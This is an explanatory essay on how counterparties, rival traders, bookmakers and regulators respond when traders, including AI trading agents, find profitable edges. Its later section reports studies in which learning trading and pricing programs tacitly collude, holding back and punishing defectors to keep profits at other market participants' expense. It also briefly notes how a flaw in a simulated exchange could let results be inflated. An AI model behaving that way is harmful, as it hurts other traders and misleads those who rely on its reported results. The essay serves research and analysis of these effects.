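# How Markets and Institutions Respond When AI Agents Find Profitable Edges

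## What an edge is and how the other side can respond

In trading and gambling, an edge is a repeatable opportunity with positive expected profit after costs. For example, a bettor has an edge when a bookmaker keeps offering odds that are too generous, and a stock trader has one when prices keep reacting too slowly to a certain kind of news. The profit usually comes from the counterparty, who takes the other side of the bet or trade and bears the loss. Few edges last unchanged, because counterparties can change their prices, turn the winner away or stop trading altogether, and other traders who notice the profit try to get to it first.

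AI agents have made the subject more pressing. These programs use a language model or another learned system to decide and act for a user. In September 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to millions of customers, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

### Expected value, costs and capacity

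Decimal odds give the total payout per unit staked, with the stake included. A winning bet at decimal odds w therefore makes a profit of w − 1, and a losing bet costs 1. If the outcome has true probability p, the expected profit per unit staked is

p(w − 1) − (1 − p) = pw − 1.

The odds are fair when the expected profit per dollar, pw − 1, is zero, so fair odds are w = 1/p. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) describes a football-betting experiment in which 47.2% of the real-money bets won and the average odds in the historical simulation were 2.30. With p = 0.472 and w = 2.30, pw is 1.0856, and the bettor expects to make about 8.6 cents on each dollar. Fair odds would have been about 2.12.

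But nobody observes p directly. At odds of 2.30, a bettor breaks even by winning 43.5% of the time. A win rate of 47.2% over 265 bets, the size of the real-money sample, has a standard error of about three percentage points. That rate is not much more than one standard error above break-even, so on those bets alone, luck could plausibly explain the gap.

Even small costs can take up much of the 8.6% expected profit, because an edge is a small difference between two much larger quantities. If the odds slip from 2.30 to 2.20 before the bet is placed, the expected profit falls to 3.8%. A fee of 2% of the stake would then take more than half of that. A share trader similarly has to subtract commission, the spread (the gap between the buying and selling prices) and the amount the trader's own order moves the price.

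That last cost grows with the size of the order, so an edge has a capacity, which is the amount traders can stake before their own orders remove the profit. Suppose the 8.6% return applies only to a very small stake, and the return on the whole stake falls in a straight line to zero at $1,000. A $500 stake then earns the most, $21.50 at a 4.3% return, and a $1,000 stake earns nothing.

In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, Farmer derived this shape from a simple model in which buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. If π is the original mispricing, c the capital a trader commits and b the price movement per unit of capital, the profit is roughly (π − bc)c. This is an inverted parabola in c that peaks at c = π/(2b). A lone trader who understands this stops at the peak, leaving half of the mispricing in place, while one who keeps reinvesting without allowing for the effect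 on prices eventually eliminates all of it.

Competing traders shrink a mispricing further than a single trader would. When N traders each maximise their own profit, the equations give a remaining mispricing of π/(N + 1). (Farmer's text has π/N, but the algebra gives N + 1.) In the betting example, nine independent bettors would stake $100 each, push the edge down to 0.86% and share a total profit of about $7.70, whereas a single bettor would have made $21.50.

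How quickly profit falls as a strategy grows depends on what it trades. *The Capacity of Trading Strategies*, by Landier, Simon and Thesmar, derives a slower decline for strategies that trade liquid stocks, which change hands easily without moving the price much, and for strategies whose signals take longer to fade. Capacity is smaller for thinly traded assets, and AI systems may reduce it further. *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) tests a system that recommends baskets of assets to investors. It charges each trade 10 basis points (hundredths of one percent) plus an amount that rises with the square root of the order's share of average daily trading. An order equal to 1% of daily trading costs 20 basis points, and one equal to 4% costs 30. The system kept its advantage after these costs for a single retail investor. But if every user receives the same list, their orders converge on the same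 thinly traded assets, which reduces capacity. The exact thresholds are not very reliable because the volumes came from one brokerage's records, not the whole market.

### Where edges come from

Some edges come from better information, when the trader's estimate of p is closer to the truth than the one behind the price. Others come from speed, when everyone will soon agree on the right price and the profit goes to whoever trades at the old one first. The same piece of news can move from one category to the other within minutes. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that US stock prices from 2026 showed no further measurable movement in a headline's direction an hour after its publication, so a trader who reads the news carefully but late has no edge left.

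An edge can also come from a counterparty's error, and some errors by AI agents are well documented. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two fleets of agents trading cryptocurrency. In the first, which traded users' real money, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within a single hour. Agents in the second fleet, most of which traded simulated money at live prices, saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They picked the third asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Their typical leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) was five to one in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. If such orders used real money, a rival who knew how the list worked could buy the third asset just before the agents did. Barton and colleagues did not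 show that anyone had profited from these habits.

The remaining source of an edge is a flaw in the rules, which can be profitable even when every price is right. The second fleet's simulated exchange filled orders of any size at the current price. Someone whose pay depended on the results could have placed enormous orders and booked profits they could not have made in a real market.

The source of an edge limits which remedies work. A bookmaker who has misjudged a match can correct the odds. But if a bonus scheme pays customers more than they must lose to qualify for it, correcting the odds won't help, and the bookmaker has to rewrite the scheme.

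### Who reacts, and how

A bookmaker bears the loss directly. *Optimal Bookmaking* (Lorig, Zhou and Zou, 2019) describes bookmakers as controlling the prices of bets but not how many bets people place on each outcome. When too much money arrives on one side, the bookmaker can raise the price of that side or lower the price of the other. This reduces the risk of a large loss, but in the paper's account the bookmaker gives up some expected profit. A market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, faces much the same problem.

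Rival traders react to an edge because they want it too, though they lose nothing when someone else finds it. A venue is an exchange, betting pool or platform that sets the rules under which others trade. It earns fees whoever wins, and the winners may be among its most active customers, but it has reason to act once the losers start to leave. A regulator bears no trading loss and responds to concerns about fairness, fraud or stability. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, made AI agents a new topic in its oversight report for 2026. For generative AI in general, the report discusses keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Such records would make it easier to work out afterwards what an agent had done.

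These parties produce a cycle of discovery, exploitation, detection, response and renewed search. Discovery is slow because a trader has to tell a real pattern from a lucky one. Professionals regard a strategy as good if its average yearly excess return equals the typical yearly variation in that return. By Farmer's calculation, such a strategy needs about four years of trading before its results are two standard deviations above what chance would produce. Anyone who tries twenty worthless strategies may well find one that looks good.

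Trading on an edge gradually reveals it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) treats a trader's private knowledge as a stock of information that leaks into prices with every order. In that model, a trader who must complete a fixed amount of trading in a fixed time reveals the least by trading at a steady rate. The other side may first notice its losses or earlier signs of the trader's skill. Monitoring is now partly automated, and FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that monitor trading for manipulation and insider dealing as one type of AI agent.

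Once someone detects an edge, the response depends on who noticed it and what they control. Whoever sets the odds or quoted price can move it until the bet is no longer worth making. A bookmaker can also cut the customer's maximum stake or close the account, which leaves the price unchanged for everyone else and is therefore attractive when the other customers lose. A counterparty that cannot tell skilled customers from unskilled ones may leave the market, since any open offer tends to attract people who know it is mispriced (economists call this adverse selection). If the edge comes from speed, the likely response is a race in which both those who post out-of-date prices and those who hunt for them spend money to be first. Venues and regulators can change the rules to remove the opportunity or exclude certain traders. If the counterparty is a learning system, its developers or its own updating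 procedure can retrain it on the encounters it lost.

An adaptive counterparty is one that does any of these things in response to its own losses or signs of the trader's skill. The trader then has to search again, often for something more elaborate. Farmer borrowed the biologists' term "red-queen effects" for the result, in which strategies have to become more and more complicated just to stay even.

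### AI agents and fixed trading programs

Computers traded long before language models existed. A fixed trading program applies a rule that a person wrote, such as buying when the price crosses its 200-day average, until a person changes the code. In an agent built on a large language model, as Wang describes it, the software puts prices, indicators and news into a prompt at each decision, asks the model what to buy and sell, and sends the resulting orders to a broker or a simulator. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides such a system into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, and treats adaptation as a further dimension, since the agent may change its behaviour in response to results. The wider class of AI agents also includes programs that learn by trial and error without a language model.

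An agent can therefore act on a sentence that its designers never anticipated, and it can try something new without being rewritten. It is also less predictable. In Wang's tests, the returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

In practice the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because agents in two studies carried out simple instructions much as an ordinary program would. Barton and colleagues found that settings and screen layout shaped their agents' behaviour more than anything in the written strategy. Moving the risk slider up one level raised leverage by about 0.4 on average. Wang found that a single instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut one agent's share in stocks by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons.

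AI agents have also shown little ability to find edges. Wang ran six models 91 times over three periods of the US stock market, and no run produced a significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to familiar styles of investing would have earned. Barton and colleagues saw no edge in either fleet; agents in the second closed 41% of their trades at a profit, against 50% for a comparable sample of retail traders. Wang's models were small or mid-sized, and both studies covered agents working mainly from prices, news and instructions in busy markets. The studies therefore offer little evidence about stronger models, or about agents that look for flaws in a venue's rules.

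### Why a backtest overstates an edge

Traders usually check a strategy with a backtest, which calculates what it would have earned on historical data. Many things can inflate the result, and careful work removes some of them. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after a headline about good earnings or a better outlook and bets against it after bad news. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When it could trade only after each headline was published, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first version had traded at prices set before the news came out.

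Trading costs are another familiar problem. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Of the 14 to which trading costs applied, none documented them in full and seven reported nothing about them. The paper also notes that deducting fees from a fixed list of past trades is not enough when costs or delays would have changed which trades came next.

Even with better timestamps and more complete costs, a test on historical data leaves out how the other side would react, because nobody was running the strategy when the data was recorded. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) warns that a program trained on replayed data may learn to exploit conditions that would disappear if the market could respond. Recent work on AI traders has the same gap. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market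 Order Books* (2026) matches recorded orders against its agents' quotes and explicitly assumes that no recorded participant reprices, withdraws or behaves differently because of those quotes. *MOIRA* (2026), which tests language-model agents that trade pairs of stocks, acknowledges that its fixed price history omits the effect of the agents' own trades. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for prediction-market strategies, can only approximate counterparties that adapt.

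Taking a fixed percentage off the result is a poor way to allow for the other side's reactions, because those reactions are selective. Suppose half of a bettor's wagers have an edge of 14% and half an edge of 3.2%, for an average of 8.6%. The average would stay the same if a bookmaker refused half of the wagers at random, but it would fall to 3.2% if the bookmaker refused the better half. Kaunitz and colleagues ran into stake limits that their simulations had not included, and they doubted that the limits were random.

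Because a backtest leaves out other traders' responses, it can also understate a strategy's profits. In Farmer's model, for example, a trader gains when others follow a position the trader has already taken. But attracting such followers takes luck, whereas a counterparty who is losing money has a reason to respond for as long as the losses continue.

The main alternative is to build an artificial market and let the strategy trade inside it. Balch and colleagues filled theirs with hundreds of simple automated traders whose orders depend partly on the current price, so a large purchase changes what happens next. *Towards Evology* (2023) does something similar with a model of US mutual funds, adding a small fund that runs whatever strategy the user specifies. These simulations include the effect of the strategy's own trading and some crowding, but Balch and colleagues acknowledge that it is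 unclear whether the artificial market is realistic. Background traders that respond only to prices also cannot close a winning trader's account or change the exchange's rules.

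## How competition uses up an edge

An edge can disappear even if the losing side never reacts. Other traders notice the same opportunity, and their orders move the price until the remaining profit is too small to attract anyone else.

### From a mispriced share to a vanishing profit

Suppose a share costs $100 and good research shows that it will be worth $102 in a month. Each fund that learns this buys the same number of shares, which pushes the price up by 40 cents. The first fund pays $100.20 a share on average and expects to make $1.80. The second expects $1.40, the third $1.00 and the fourth 60 cents. A fifth fund would make only 20 cents, so if trading costs 50 cents a share, it doesn't buy. The price stops at $101.60, and the last 40 cents of mispricing remain because nobody can profit by trading on them.

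The early funds do well in this example. But if the same kind of mispricing returns every month, the later funds will try to buy sooner, and the first fund can no longer count on paying $100.20. Over very short periods, this competition becomes a race for speed. Traders who think a share is overpriced can also sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. Their sales push the price down.

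This takes time, because money has to reach the people who know about the edge. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) reviews Berk and Green's 2004 argument that capital keeps flowing towards a source of profit until returns fall to break-even. It also reviews later work, which found that capital moves slowly towards attractive trades even when the opportunity is easy to see.

### Why some mispricing has to remain

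In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect all information that is costly to gather. If they did, anyone could learn what researchers had found by looking at the price, and the researchers would earn nothing by trading on it. They would stop paying for research, and the price would no longer reflect the results. A market in which nobody does research is not stable either, because the first person to do some would profit from it.

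The market settles where prices are wrong by just enough for trading profits to cover the cost of research. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random buying and selling keeps the price from revealing everything the researchers know. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, also conclude from the model that informed trading can survive only if the market stays somewhat inefficient.

The earlier betting example shows how much of an edge might remain. In that example, an 8.6% edge shrinks to zero as the total stake reaches $1,000. If N bettors each choose their stake independently, each earns 86/(N + 1)² dollars. Suppose each must first spend $3 on research. Four bettors would earn $3.44 each, slightly more than the research costs, but a fifth would reduce everyone's earnings to $2.39. So only four enter, and a 1.72% edge remains. If the research cost only 50 cents, twelve bettors would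 enter and the edge would fall to 0.66%.

More generally, if F is the cost of research and b is how much each dollar staked reduces the edge, entry stops when the remaining edge is close to √(bF). A larger initial mispricing attracts more traders, but the remaining edge is about the same. Cutting the cost of research to a quarter halves the remaining edge. On this reasoning, AI agents that make research cheaper should shrink edges without eliminating them.

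### What happened to 97 published predictors

Academic journals provide a good test of this, because a paper's publication date is roughly when an edge became public. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff collected 97 characteristics, such as company size and recent share-price performance, that earlier studies had found to predict which US stocks would do better than others. For most of these characteristics, they built a portfolio that bought the 20% of stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short the 20% with the worst.

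They then compared three periods. The portfolios returned an average of 58.2 basis points (0.582%) a month in the years the original studies used, 40.2 between the end of those samples and publication, and 26.4 after publication. A regression that compares each portfolio with its own earlier record estimates the two declines at 15.0 and 33.7 basis points. These estimates give the paper's headline results, that returns were 26% lower out of sample, meaning on data the original researchers had not used, and 58% lower after publication.

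The middle period lets researchers separate luck from competition. Researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, so some published patterns are flukes. A fluke should fade as soon as new data come in, whether or not anyone has read the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline as the most that luck and similar biases could explain. These may explain less than that, because some traders read drafts before publication and may already have been trading on them. The further decline of 32 percentage points came after publication, and they attribute it to investors who learned from the research.

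Several other findings support that reading:

- After publication, the number of shares traded in the affected stocks rose by 18.7%, after allowing for the general growth in trading.
- Short sellers moved in. The share of stock sold short was already 0.143 percentage points higher among the stocks that the strategy sold than among those it bought, and publication added another 0.315 points to the gap.
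- The predictors with the highest original returns lost the most. After publication, returns were also lower where the stocks were cheap and easy to trade.
- Before publication, a portfolio's returns moved with those of other unpublished predictors. Afterwards they moved with those of published ones, as one would expect if the same traders were now buying and selling both groups.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the original returns were only a reward for bearing risk. Investors who want to avoid a risk have no reason to start accepting it just because a journal has described it.

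But publication may not explain all 32 points. Trading became much cheaper over the same decades, so returns might have fallen even if nobody had read the papers. McLean and Pontiff checked this by removing the changes that all the predictors shared in each month. Returns were then about 31% lower out of sample and 53% lower after publication, a gap of about 22 points, so part of the original 32 may reflect a general decline. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) adds that changes in volatility, in the stocks being compared, or in the reward that investors demand for risk can produce a similar pattern, as can chance. A falling return therefore does not prove that a strategy has become crowded, meaning that many traders are acting on the same edge.

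### Whether the decline appears elsewhere

The decline is about as large after adjusting for risk. Across 60 published strategies, the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by how much that return varies, fell by an average of 43% after publication. The reason is less clear. Strategies lost more if they had complicated formulas or if their results depended on a few extreme observations. Both are signs of overfitting, which means fitting a rule too closely to past data. These signs predicted the decline better than measures of how easy a strategy was to trade. The best single predictor was the publication date, with newer strategies losing more. That could reflect either overfitting or competition, because later researchers may have had to search harder for a pattern and later traders may have copied it faster.

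One way to tell luck from competition is to test a strategy on years before the original sample. Linnainmaa and Roberts tested 36 US strategies based on company accounts on both earlier and later years. Returns beyond what market exposure would explain were about 60% lower in both periods than in the original samples. Competition from traders who had read the research cannot explain the lower returns in the earlier years, so Linnainmaa and Roberts blamed data mining, the practice of searching through data until something appears to work.

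Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing 241 anomalies (patterns in returns that standard theory does not explain) in 39 stock markets. In the United States, returns fell 38% after the original sample ended and 62% after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's results. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline. The change after publication ranged from a fall of 19% to a rise of 42%, depending on how they grouped the countries and weighted the stocks.

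Returns abroad in the later periods were about two-thirds as large as the original American ones. If the patterns had been flukes in American data, they should have been weak or absent abroad. Jacobs and Müller conclude that most of the anomalies were real and that traders competed them away in the United States. They suggest that barriers to investing across borders protected the same mispricings elsewhere.

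Small companies and thin trading cannot be the only barriers. Jacobs and Müller compared the United States with other major markets, using only large companies and strategies that had been similarly profitable in both. Returns fell by 76% to 82% in the United States and by 25% to 38% in the other markets, even though investors in Tokyo and Frankfurt could read the same journals. Evidently, a published edge disappears only if somebody also has the money, market access and inclination to trade on it.

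More recently, Chen and Welch (2026) found even less profit left in the United States when they examined about 200 published strategies in *What Useful Alphas?*. The median return was 48 basis points a month through 2005 and 19 afterwards. Without the smallest companies, which large investors can hardly trade, the later figure was only 7 basis points. Trading costs would probably take all of that, because many of these strategies replace a large part of their holdings every month.

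Even the strategies that seem to survive may just have been lucky. Chen and Welch calculated how much the strategies' measured results would differ by chance if all of them were worthless, and the actual differences were only slightly larger. After they corrected for chance, the best strategy's return fell from 66 basis points a month to 6.

Chen and Welch compare two periods rather than following each strategy from its own publication date. Their figures therefore combine the effects of publication and of cheaper, faster trading, and they name both as causes. Most of what survived was in small, thinly traded companies, where a large fund could not have earned much from it. This fits the earlier point about capacity.

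Still, the average published strategy in the wider market has kept part of its return, which the theory of competition should explain. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, suggest that part of the profit is visible only in hindsight. They studied 177 strategies and found that the ideal split of money between a new strategy and an ordinary index fund would still have beaten the index after publication. But nobody knew the ideal split at the time. When they calculated it from the data available before publication, the average gain was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

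Investors who combine many strategies can do better, according to Gonçalves and colleagues. But these investors know their estimates are unreliable, so they trade cautiously and leave some of the mispricing in place. Like research costs, this uncertainty gives traders a reason to stop trading before the mispricing is gone.

### A half-life for edges among AI traders

None of these studies measures what happens when the competing traders are AI systems. Meng and Chen offer a formula for it. They define an edge's half-life as the time in which it loses half of its initial excess return:

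half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the edge would fade without AI traders, and δ is the extra decay rate they cause. The formula includes ln 2, about 0.693, because anything that shrinks at a constant rate r halves every ln 2 / r. The two rates add up, so a second cause of decay always shortens the half-life.

Meng and Chen set the natural decay rate, θ, at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 0.693/0.012, or about 58 months. They put the current half-life at 18 months, which requires a total decay rate of 0.0385 a month. AI traders must therefore be adding about 0.0265 a month, more than twice the natural rate.

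In the model, δ depends on the number of institutions, the share of them that use AI, how aggressively they trade, how similar their signals are and how far their orders move the price. A signal here is an AI system's estimate of a pattern in returns. The paper assumes that 70% of institutions use AI and sets the similarity of their signals at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

AI systems also weaken their own signals when developers retrain them, because the new training data come from a market in which AI traders have already reduced the mispricing. In those data, the signal has a fraction θ/(θ + δ) of its original strength, which is 0.012/0.0385, or about 31%, with the numbers above. But new mispricings also arise, for example when index funds have to sell a stock for reasons unrelated to its value. Whether a signal lasts depends on whether new mispricings arise faster than AI traders remove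 them.

The process ends in what the paper calls a Red Queen equilibrium, the same image Farmer used. Institutions keep spending on AI because they would fall behind if they stopped, but their trading gains only cover the cost. The result resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's, but the paper also claims that institutions spend more than is good for the market as a whole.

The 18-month figure is much less solid than the formula makes it look. The abstract presents it as a result of the model, but the paper's list of parameters gives 18 months as the half-life of recent strategies and calculates δ from it, so the formula necessarily produces 18 months.

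Most of the remaining evidence comes from calibrated simulations, in which Meng and Chen generated artificial data and adjusted them to resemble real markets. In one simulation, investors' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. In another, the typical quantitative fund's yearly excess return fell from 3.6% to 1.0%, but they had set up that simulation to match a shortening of half-lives from 60 months to 18. They also found that AI-related terms in real company filings rose more than fiftyfold, which shows that institutions talk much more about AI but not that AI has shortened the life of any edge. Meng and Chen acknowledge that the causal link has yet to be established.

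The 58-month starting point is also uncertain. Meng and Chen base it on the work of McLean and Pontiff, who estimated an average decline rather than a half-life and knew of no theory that predicts the shape of the decline. If returns had halved every 58 months after publication, they would have been about 13% lower on average over the first two years and about 71% lower between the fifth and thirteenth years. McLean and Pontiff found that they were more than a third lower in the first two years and about 58% lower after the fifth. Their yearly estimates are noisy, but they look more like an early drop followed by a plateau than a steady decay.

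### Whether AI traders share the same signals

Meng and Chen admit that they chose the similarity of AI signals freely, and the half-life depends heavily on it. Halving the similarity from 0.6 to 0.3, with everything else unchanged, would lengthen the half-life from 18 months to about 27. With no similarity, AI traders would add nothing to the decay, and the half-life would go back to 58 months.

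That last result is strange. The formula for δ multiplies the whole effect by the similarity of the signals, but traders' combined orders push the price towards its correct value even when their errors are unrelated. Suppose a hundred funds discover that a share is too cheap, and their mistakes about how cheap are unrelated. They all still buy, and the price still rises towards the right level. The model's own equations describe AI traders this way, since each one sees the true pattern plus some error, and the similarity parameter controls only how much of the error they have in common.

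The formula also divides by price impact, although the model's pricing equation multiplies orders by it. As written, the formula implies that a given amount of buying removes a mispricing more slowly in a market where buying moves the price more. The general idea that more AI traders shorten an edge's life holds despite these problems, because it follows from ordinary competition, but the specific numbers have little support.

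When AI traders make the same correct discovery, they compete for the same profit and the edge disappears sooner. A shared mistake can instead push a price away from its proper value, creating an edge for anyone who does not make it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a related point about market design. Markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, but that argument assumes that their errors are independent. Agents that use the same model or have similar training data may make the same errors.

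Meng and Chen expect AI traders to become more alike for three reasons. Everyone can buy the best data, managers risk their careers less by using a standard method, and AI systems can copy a new idea within days of its publication. But a fund that finds a signal nobody else has can earn more from it, so crowding gives funds a reason to look elsewhere. Meng and Chen reply that others would soon copy the new signal too. That is plausible for a published idea but less so for one that a fund keeps to itself, although the fund's trades may gradually reveal it.

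There is little direct evidence on language-model agents, and it is mixed. Barton and colleagues' cryptocurrency agents crowded into the same token, but Wang's repeated runs of a single model earned noticeably different returns. Agents that use the same model don't always make the same trades, and shared instructions or a shared list of assets may do more to make their trades similar. Meng and Chen suggest using institutions' actual holdings to estimate how similar the trades are, which would be more useful than another simulation. They propose, for example, checking how often funds that use AI buy and sell the same stocks in the same quarter.

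### When learning traders hold back

So far, every trader has competed as hard as was profitable, but traders would earn more as a group if they held back. In the bet with an 8.6% edge, nine independent bettors stake $100 each and make 86 cents apiece. If they limited themselves to about $56 each, they would make $2.39 apiece, because the edge would shrink only to 4.3%. But any one of them could then raise its stake to about $278 and make $6.64, at the others' expense. Without an agreement, the restraint would probably collapse.

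Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated traders could learn to hold back anyway, without communicating or being told to cooperate. The traders earned more than they would have under competition. This is evidence against lower returns, though Meng and Chen cite the work as a reason to expect them.

In the simulated market, a few informed traders receive information about an asset's value. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are random, and investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price. It sees the total orders from informed and noise traders but cannot tell which is which, and it tries to keep both its pricing errors and its own holdings small. The same traders meet each period to trade a new asset.

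The informed traders use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much each possible trade will earn in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value. At first the program often trades at random. Over time it increasingly picks the trade with the highest estimate and updates that estimate with the result.

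Dou and colleagues found two ways such programs come to trade cautiously. The first, which they call "artificial intelligence," works through the threat of punishment. The programs all trade cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. If it moved sharply, which suggests that somebody traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while. Everyone's profit then falls, so a program that trades aggressively for extra profit now earns less later.

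Nobody programs this behaviour into them. Aggressive trading looks very profitable early on, when the other programs are trading at random. Once they all trade aggressively, profits fall, and the programs lower their estimates of what aggressive trading earns. Through occasional experiments, they then find that caution earns more after a moderate price move. As more programs become cautious, moderate moves become more common, which reinforces the habit. Aggressive trading is still the best choice after a sharp price move, which produces the punishment.

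This restraint works only if traders can tell from the price whether somebody has stopped cooperating. There must be little random trading, because a large random order looks much like an aggressive rival's order. There must also be many investors who ignore news about the asset's value. Without them, the market maker's price follows the informed traders' orders so closely that each trader already has to hide its information by trading cautiously, and traders can then learn too little about each other from the price. In the theoretical model in the 2023 version of Dou and colleagues' paper, restraint also becomes harder to sustain as the number of informed traders grows.

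The second route, called "artificial stupidity," needs no punishment. If a program trades aggressively and random orders happen to move the price against it, the loss lowers its estimate of how profitable aggressive trading is. It then stops trading that way and never learns that it was only unlucky. A lucky gain does less lasting harm, because the program keeps trading aggressively and later results correct the estimate. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive trades that would have been profitable, and all of them become too cautious.

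This bias produces restraint in markets where the first mechanism fails, such as those with a lot of random trading or few investors who ignore the news. But it depends on the traders being equally limited. The 2023 version says that high profits are more likely when traders use similar algorithms and nobody seeks an advantage with a better one. A trader with a better algorithm could notice the untouched profit and take it. The others would not punish that trader, because they are cautious by mistake and are not watching for defectors.

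Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" when Dou and colleagues themselves say that there is no agreement, communication or intent. US antitrust enforcement looks for exactly those things, which Dou and colleagues see as a gap in the law. Whatever the behavior is called, the traders' higher profits come at the expense of others in the market, and prices become less informative because their trades reveal less of their information.

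Other kinds of AI systems have behaved similarly when setting prices or production. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied pairs of more advanced learning programs that set prices for competing products. They could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, which would take 137 years at one price a day but about five weeks at one a minute. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. The simulated market was unusually simple, with two identical firms and no unpredictable changes in demand.

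Language models can also keep prices above the competitive level. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had models from the GPT-4 generation run competing firms, each choosing how much to produce. The firms produced less than they would have under competition, and prices sometimes reached twice the competitive level. The models chose well against opponents that always competed, so the high prices were not simply the result of poor play. When the researchers made the few largest firms choose the most profitable response to recent market results, prices returned to the competitive level.

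That experiment suggests that in financial markets, restraint among AI traders lasts only while nobody with enough money competes for the profits they pass up. The simulations by Dou and colleagues fix the number of informed traders in advance, whereas anyone with capital could trade on the published stock predictors. Restraint is therefore more likely to protect an edge that requires private data, special access or expensive equipment, which only a few firms have. In a large public market, one newcomer with a better model may be enough to end that restraint.

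## How bookmakers detect and restrict winning customers

Competition erodes an edge by moving the price for everyone. A bookmaker can instead leave its odds unchanged and restrict who may bet at them and how much.

### Stake factors and closing line value

Online bookmakers set a normal maximum bet for each market. A customer's own limit is that maximum multiplied by their stake factor. If the normal maximum is $1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet $50, and one with a factor of 2 can bet $2,000. With a factor of zero, the account stays open but the customer cannot bet.

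A low stake factor reduces how much a customer can bet, but not the edge on each dollar. At an edge of 8.6%, the expected profit is $86 on a $1,000 bet and $4.30 on a $50 bet, though finding the bet takes the same work.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), which includes a staff memo on how the state's bookmakers limit customers, mentions closing line value alongside stake factors. Closing line value measures how much better a customer's odds were than the odds when betting closed. If a customer backs a team at 2.30 and the odds close at 2.12, a winning bet pays about 8.5% more than it would have at the closing odds. Closing odds are usually more accurate than earlier ones because they reflect late team news and all the bets placed before the close. Someone who regularly beats them probably knows something before the bookmaker does, or is quick to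 notice when its odds are out of date.

Closing line value is an imperfect measure. If a bookmaker cuts its odds because a customer just bet, that customer's closing line value rises whether or not the bet was good. A bettor can also have an edge without beating the closing odds. In their largest simulation, Kaunitz and colleagues placed every bet at a bookmaker's closing odds, so the closing line value at that bookmaker was zero, but the bets still returned 3.5%.

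### Why restrict a customer instead of correcting the price

Kaunitz and colleagues explain that bookmakers may offer some generous odds deliberately, either to attract customers or to bring in bets on one side when they have taken too many on the other.

Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.30 on a team whose fair odds are 2.12 to attract new customers. If a thousand people bet $10 each, the offer costs the bookmaker about $860, but many of them will stay and lose money on other bets. If ten skilled bettors also stake $1,000 each, the offer costs another $860, and they will probably return only for the next generous price. Cutting the odds to 2.12 would save both amounts but end the promotion. Cutting the ten bettors' stake factors to 0.01 reduces their part of the cost to $8.60 without the other customers noticing.

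Restricting the customer also helps when the price is a mistake, because a large bookmaker offers thousands of prices and does not know which are wrong. Casual customers take some odds that are too high and some that are too low, so the errors roughly cancel out, but skilled bettors take only those that are too high. The bookmaker could lower all its odds, but then casual customers would get a worse deal and might go to a rival. A single restriction on a skilled bettor's account limits how much that bettor can win from every future mistake.

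But a bookmaker that turns skilled bettors away also loses the information in their bets. CBS Sports reported that Joe Brennan Jr., executive chairman of PrimeSports, a smaller bookmaker in New Jersey and Ohio, welcomes skilled bettors because "those players are working for us, in a way," particularly in less popular leagues. If one of them stakes $500 at 2.30, PrimeSports would expect to lose $43. If it then cuts the odds to 2.12 before another $10,000 arrives on the same side, it avoids an expected loss of $860. A bookmaker that lets the skilled bettor stake only $25 gets much the same information for an expected loss of about $2, which may be one reason to limit a customer's stakes instead of closing the account.

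A bookmaker may also try to cancel bets it has already accepted. During baseball's 2025 playoffs, a DraftKings employee wrongly marked the player Nathan Lukes as not taking part, which let a customer combine several bets on Lukes's hits into parlays. A parlay pays out only if every part wins, and multiplying the odds of the parts gives a fair price only when the parts are independent. If a player has a 50% chance of at least one hit and a 25% chance of at least two, the fair odds are 2 and 4, which multiply to 8. But a player with two hits also has one, so the combined bet wins 25% of the time and pays back an average of $2 for every dollar staked.

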